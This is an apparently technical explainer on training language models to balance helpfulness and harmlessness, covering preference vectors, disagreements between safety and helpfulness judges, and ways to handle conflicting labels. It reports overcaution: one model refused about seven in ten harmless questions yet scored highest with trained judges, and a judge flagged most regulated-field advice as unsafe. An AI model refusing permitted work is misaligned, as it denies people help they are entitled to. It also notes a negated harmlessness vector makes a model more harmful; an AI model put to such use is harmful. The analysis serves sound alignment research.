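The researchers start with one base model and use DPO to train four copies. One learns from the helpfulness labels and another from the harmlessness labels. The other two learn from the same labels with the winner and loser swapped, so one becomes less helpful and the other more harmful. Subtracting each swapped model from its counterpart gives a preference vector, $\phi$, for each quality. The final model is

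$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The developer can change either coefficient $\eta$ in seconds, without a GPU or further training. In tests with coefficients from −1 to 1, helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly.

The table compares methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with both coefficients set to 1. Trained reward and cost models scored the answers, and the times are for eight H100 GPUs.

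| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| DPO on merged labels, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors made with reinforcement learning | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% | not given |

Preference vectors produced a more helpful but less harmless model than Safe RLHF, in about a fifth of the time. In a small human evaluation, the preference-vector model won 77.5% of comparisons on helpfulness and 52.2% on harmlessness, against 31.8% and 55.0% for Safe RLHF.

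The lower refusal rate probably comes more from DPO than from the vectors. Ordinary DPO on merged labels produced even fewer refusals, and when the researchers built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead, the model refused about seven in ten harmless questions. That model also got the highest scores from the trained judges for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so those scores did not reflect its excessive refusals at all.

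Four training runs take more computing time than the single run needed for merged labels, which took one hour. They are worthwhile if the developer expects to change the balance several times. There is still no principled way to choose the coefficients, so the researchers tried different values and settled on 1. The vectors can also interfere with each other. When the researchers added two more, for honesty and for supportive counselling, a smaller Llama model's harmlessness score fell from 3.59 to 2.67 and its helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01. Anyone with access to the harmlessness vector can also make the model more harmful by giving the vector a negative coefficient.

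Chittepu and colleagues' method samples several answers to each request and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$, without changing the model's weights. To find the multiplier $\lambda$, they score sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the value at which the average cost would meet the limit. They found a multiplier of 0.6 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer who changes the limit only has to repeat this search, but the model has to generate several answers to every request. The multiplier may also be wrong if real requests differ from the sample prompts. In their tests with the Llama model, Safe RLHF gave the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

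## What should be done when the two judges disagree?

An answer can score high on helpfulness and low on safety, or the reverse, for three reasons. The two goals may really conflict, one judge may have made a mistake, or the policy may not make clear what counts as harm. Only a real conflict reflects the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the developer should correct mistakes and clarify the policy before deciding what to do with the remaining cases.

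### Three causes of disagreement

Meta plotted the scores that its two Llama 2 reward models gave to answers in its safety test. Some safe answers had high safety scores and low helpfulness scores, and some unsafe answers had the reverse. Meta printed an example of each:

| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run | Refusal, with advice to be honest | 0.95 | 0.20 |
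| How a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up | Full explanation, with a warning that such schemes are illegal | 0.21 | 0.98 |

The refusal is an example of a real conflict. It is safe but doesn't give the user what they asked for, so both scores are reasonable.

The Ponzi scheme example is harder to classify. Meta counts the explanation as unsafe, which would make this a real conflict too. But the answer defines the fraud, lists its usual steps and describes how it collapses, much as an encyclopedia would. If the policy allows that, the safety judge made a mistake. If the policy doesn't cover explanations of well-known frauds, no score is clearly right. The two scores would be the same in all three cases.

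*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged an answer safe in English but judged its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings. The English version lacked them too, so at least one of the verdicts must be wrong.

The same study has an example of an unclear policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most answers about regulated fields such as finance as unsafe, explaining that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges were much more lenient. All the judges had to decide whether each response was safe, but their instructions didn't specify whether a model may give this kind of advice.

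Meta's safety reward model picked the answer that raters preferred 94.3% of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% of the time when both were safe, which is little better than chance. So when the safety and helpfulness judges prefer different answers and both answers are safe, the disagreement is probably noise. A developer can avoid such disagreements by treating two safe answers as tied on safety.

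### How often judges disagree about safety itself

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested six judges on 356 prompts. Three hundred were requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as whether to hire someone. The other 56 were about overt harms such as violence and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered every prompt, and the judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. The researchers also translated all the answers into five languages and reworded each answer to the 300 advice and decision prompts in ten ways.

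They reported both raw agreement and a measure that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two judges who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they never flag the same answer. Chance-corrected agreement is roughly

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Suppose two judges each score 100 answers:

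| | Each judge flags 10 answers | Each judge flags 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 80 | 40 |
| Both say unsafe | 0 | 40 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Chance-corrected agreement | −0.11 | 0.60 |

Raw agreement is 80% in both columns, but the judges in the first column never agree on which answers are unsafe. The real results for English answers show the same effect:

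| Criterion and type of prompt | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, regulated advice and automated decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Safety, overt harms | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness, regulated advice and automated decisions | 90.1% | 0.19 |
| Helpfulness, overt harms | 90.2% | 0.78 |

The judges agreed much more consistently on overt harms than on regulated advice, where their agreement about safety was no better than chance. One judge could account for most of the disagreement. If five judges passed every answer and the sixth flagged 79% of them, average agreement between pairs of judges would be about 74%.

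Haiku may well have been that judge, and it seems to have applied a stricter policy fairly consistently. Its safety verdicts on regulated advice had the highest chance-corrected agreement of the six judges when the researchers reworded the answers (0.65) and when they translated them (0.58). Removing Haiku from the panel would raise agreement among the judges but make the labels worse if the developer wanted the stricter policy.

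High raw agreement can mislead. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched across rewordings 98.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.13. It was also judging its own answers. A low corrected figure isn't conclusive either, because when nearly all the answers are safe, a few inconsistent verdicts can lower it sharply. Developers testing a safety judge therefore need a sample with plenty of unsafe answers.

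### Labels that don't record the question

If a developer trains one reward model on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the model gets conflicting labels with no record of whether each one judges helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that when context is hidden, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to the other answers.

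Consider the four answers to the user locked out of their car. Suppose half the labels are about helpfulness and half about safety, raters compare every pair equally often, and the labels follow the scores given earlier.

| Answer | Rivals beaten on helpfulness | Rivals beaten on safety | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full instructions | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: safe partial help | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
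| C: bare refusal | 0 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| D: refusal with an explanation | 1 | 2.5 | 0.58 |

The two refusals tie on safety, so each gets half a win against the other. Pooling the labels combines helpfulness and safety by Borda count, a rule that nobody chose. The Borda count ignores the size of each difference, so D comes first although B is twice as helpful and almost as safe. The ranking also depends on which other answers are in the data. Adding a fifth answer with 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, worse than B on both, would put B ahead of D, by 0.63 to 0.56.

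To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Conflicting labels widen the ranges. The researchers summarise this with

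$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \mu}{\text{variance of } \mu + \text{average } \sigma^2}$$

which is close to 1 when the prompt and answer explain nearly all the variation in scores. On Anthropic's 2022 data, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for both together. A second version, which spreads probability over a set of fixed scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The fall appeared in both versions without anyone telling the model that the labels answered two different questions.

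There is no universal cutoff for $r^2$, since 0.53 is the pooled result in one version and a single-goal result in the other. The developer also can't tell the cause from a low $r^2$ alone, because raters who make mistakes or interpret the policy differently lower it too. The developer still has to read the answers with the widest ranges.

A developer can also make a reward model more cautious by ranking answers on the 1st percentile of each range instead of the average score. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores about −2.7, and ranks below one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about −0.2.

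Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last two rows are for the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
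| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious ranking put the harmful answer first about half as often as the single-score model did, and was two points less accurate on helpfulness. But the model trained only on harmlessness labels did much better on jailbreaks. A developer who knows whether each label is about harmlessness or helpfulness can use that model directly, so the method is most useful for joint labels or data of unknown origin. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a policy with them.

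A developer who keeps the scores separate can penalise disagreement directly. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) use a reward that is approximately the average score minus a penalty for the variance between scores. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 on HealthBench, compared with 0.207 when they only normalised each reward separately.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, however, this penalty would treat a safe but useless answer the same as a useful but unsafe one. In the car example, A and D both average 0.65. Subtracting the variance once leaves A with 0.59 and D with 0.53, so A, the full instructions, ranks higher because its two scores are closer together.

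### What each remedy removes

After correcting the mistakes and clarifying the policy, a developer still has to handle the real conflicts. The table shows what each remedy does to the six pairs about the car.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Drop conflicting pairs | pairs in which the two judges pick different winners | D over C |
| Keep only pairs with the same winner on both qualities | those pairs, and pairs tied on either quality | nothing |
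| Add a third answer that beats both originals on both qualities | conflicting pairs for which nobody finds such an answer | D over C, and any pairs with a new answer |
| Use soft labels | no pairs, but the reason for each label | all six |
| Send the pair to a person or another judge | only pairs the reviewer rejects | all six, perhaps with new labels |

Dropping the pairs on which the judges conflict leaves data showing only that an explained refusal is better than a bare one, with nothing about whether to help. Requiring the same winner on both qualities removes even that remaining pair, C and D, because they tie on safety. It would also remove most everyday prompts, such as one where both responses are equally safe bread recipes.

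### Does dropping conflicting pairs help?

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflicted on 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, a dataset about general helpfulness, labels for three qualities conflicted on only 11.86% of pairs. Filtering conflicting pairs out of a mixture of such data would mostly remove prompts where safety matters.

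Some evidence favours filtering. Li and colleagues trained models on equally large datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had conflicting labels. As the share rose, both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse. One method trains a separate model on each goal and averages their weights. With 90% conflicting pairs, its results were close to those of the model before preference training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also found that results from training on all the pairs got much worse as conflicts increased, while results from training on selected pairs held up.

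However, removing conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs that Li and colleagues could reach by changing the weights on the two goals. We would expect this if the conflicting pairs hold most of the information about the trade-off.

More recent evidence favours keeping pairs with conflicting labels. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses which pairs to label and which quality to label each one for. They trained three models on each of three datasets, using 1,800 labels each time. When they excluded conflicting pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs, the average reward fell for every model on every dataset. The largest falls were for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. When conflicting pairs were allowed, they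 made up 50% to 60% of the pairs the method chose from that dataset.

When the two judges disagree about a pair of answers, that pair keeps producing training updates however much the policy has learned. Let $q$ be the probability with which the policy prefers the first answer, and $p$ the probability that the label for a given quality favours that answer. The expected update from that label is proportional to $q - p$. If $p$ is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, $q$ must differ from at least one of them by 0.4 or more, so the expected updates from the two labels can't both be near zero. They can be when the judges agree, once the policy agrees too. The continued updates from conflicting pairs are useful only if the training includes some way to balance the two goals.

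The studies may disagree because they treat the two labels differently. As with a single reward model, adding equally weighted DPO penalties for two opposite labels pulls the difference between the two answers' scores to 0. DPO starts with that difference at 0, so the policy learns nothing from the pair, and the penalties counteract any change in the difference that training on other pairs would cause. Averaging two models that learned opposite preferences probably has a similar effect, which would explain the poor results at 90%.

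Vu and colleagues instead calculated a separate update for each quality, then combined the updates using a method for conflicting goals from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026). Their approach could also label a conflicting pair for only one quality, so training didn't always use both labels for the same pair.

Two other experiments support this explanation. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), helpfulness and honesty labels conflicted on 24.2% of samples, although the two qualities usually rose and fell together. On those samples, training both goals through a single output lowered helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. MODPO, an established method for training on several goals, raised both scores slightly, to 0.61 and 0.34.

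*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) tested filtering out conflicting pairs in image generation, which removed 82% of the data. Filtering did worse than a method that kept these pairs and, during training, gave the model each pair's win or loss on every quality.

The studies also differ in label quality. Vu and colleagues used the same reward models to label the pairs and to grade the results, so by their measure every conflict was real. People labeled the BeaverTails data, and some of the conflicts must have been rating mistakes. Filtering would remove those mistakes along with the real conflicts. The benefits of keeping conflicts therefore depend on whether the developer trusts the labels.

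Filtering during reinforcement learning also removes borderline examples. *GD²PO* (2026), which uses such a filter, found that conflicts between helpfulness and safety persisted throughout training, whereas conflicts in tool use often faded early. A filter for helpfulness and safety would therefore keep removing borderline examples until the end of the run.

### Writing a better answer

Li and colleagues prefer to replace a conflicting pair of answers with new pairs that don't conflict. They first train one model for each goal and combine the models' predictions, with various weights, to generate new answers. The combined model then reviews each answer for flaws and rewrites it. They keep a new answer only if it scores higher than both originals on every measure. In the final training, the new answer is paired with each original and labeled as the preferred one.

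On BeaverTails, this method raised helpfulness by an average of 2.1 points and harmlessness by an average of 3.0, on the scales of the reward models used for grading. Skipping the filter made the results clearly worse, so a new answer isn't necessarily better. Applying the method to pairs without conflicts didn't help.

The filter, which relied on scores from the researchers' own trained models, was also less reliable than it sounds. The new answers were meant to be both more harmless and more helpful, but on BeaverTails the separate grading models rated them much more harmless and about 12% less helpful than the more helpful originals.

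A stricter filter might leave very little to train on. In the car example, a new answer would have to score above 0.9 for helpfulness to beat A and above 1.0 for safety to beat D, which is impossible. B, which gives safe, partial help, fails because it is less helpful than the full instructions, even though it is the kind of answer a developer would want the model to learn.

A more practical rule would accept an answer when both judges score it above a fixed level, such as 0.5. B would pass, and the developer could train the model to prefer B to A and D. Dangerous requests would need a different rule, because a refusal may be the best answer even if the helpfulness judge gives it a low score.

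### Soft labels

A soft label gives the probability that each answer is better instead of a single winner. If safety counts for 70% on a pair the judges disagree on, the safer answer gets a probability of 0.7. The policy then learns only a mild preference for that answer.

For DPO, this is mathematically identical to keeping both opposite labels and weighting their penalties 70 to 30, so it has the same weakness. Labels near 50% keep the policy where it started, and a dataset full of them teaches it very little. Li and colleagues used this weighted penalty as a baseline, and their method with new answers did much better on both datasets.

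Soft labels are better at representing one judge's uncertainty than a conflict between two judges. If a safety judge prefers the same answer in eight calls out of ten, a label of 0.8 is a reasonable record of its uncertainty. But a label of 0.5 could mean that the judge was guessing, that two judges applied different policies, or that a large gain in helpfulness exactly offset a large loss in safety. The developer should therefore store the original scores alongside the soft label.

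### Asking another judge or a person

A third judge can't settle a real conflict by majority vote, because the first two judges scored different qualities. It would have to score the responses overall, which would bring back joint scoring for the hardest pairs. Extra judges are better used to check the safety score or the helpfulness score on its own.

If three judges are each right about safety 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Shared mistakes remove that benefit. All three of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges marked student essays too harshly, so a vote among them would have kept the error. If judges follow different policies, the majority verdict also depends on who is on the panel. Two judges differed widely on the Qwen Team's hybrid model, with one rating 98.1% of its responses safe and the other 86.5%.

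Repeated scoring can still help a developer find out why a pair conflicts:

| Likely cause | Same judge, reworded answer | Several judges, same question | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by one judge | verdict often changes | most judges agree against it | correct the score |
| Unclear policy | verdict is stable | judges split, each consistently | have a person decide the rule, then rescore |
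| Real conflict | both scores are stable | judges agree on each quality | keep the pair and apply the combination rule |

This won't catch a mistake that every judge makes consistently, so people should also check a random sample of the pairs that look like real conflicts.

Sending every conflict to a human reviewer would be slow and expensive. At the rate in BeaverTails, 10,000 pairs would produce about 5,400 conflicts. Reviewers are most useful where the policy is unclear, because one decision can settle many pairs. For example, if a reviewer decides that explaining how a Ponzi scheme works is acceptable, the developer can add that rule to the safety judge's instructions and rescore every answer about well-known frauds.
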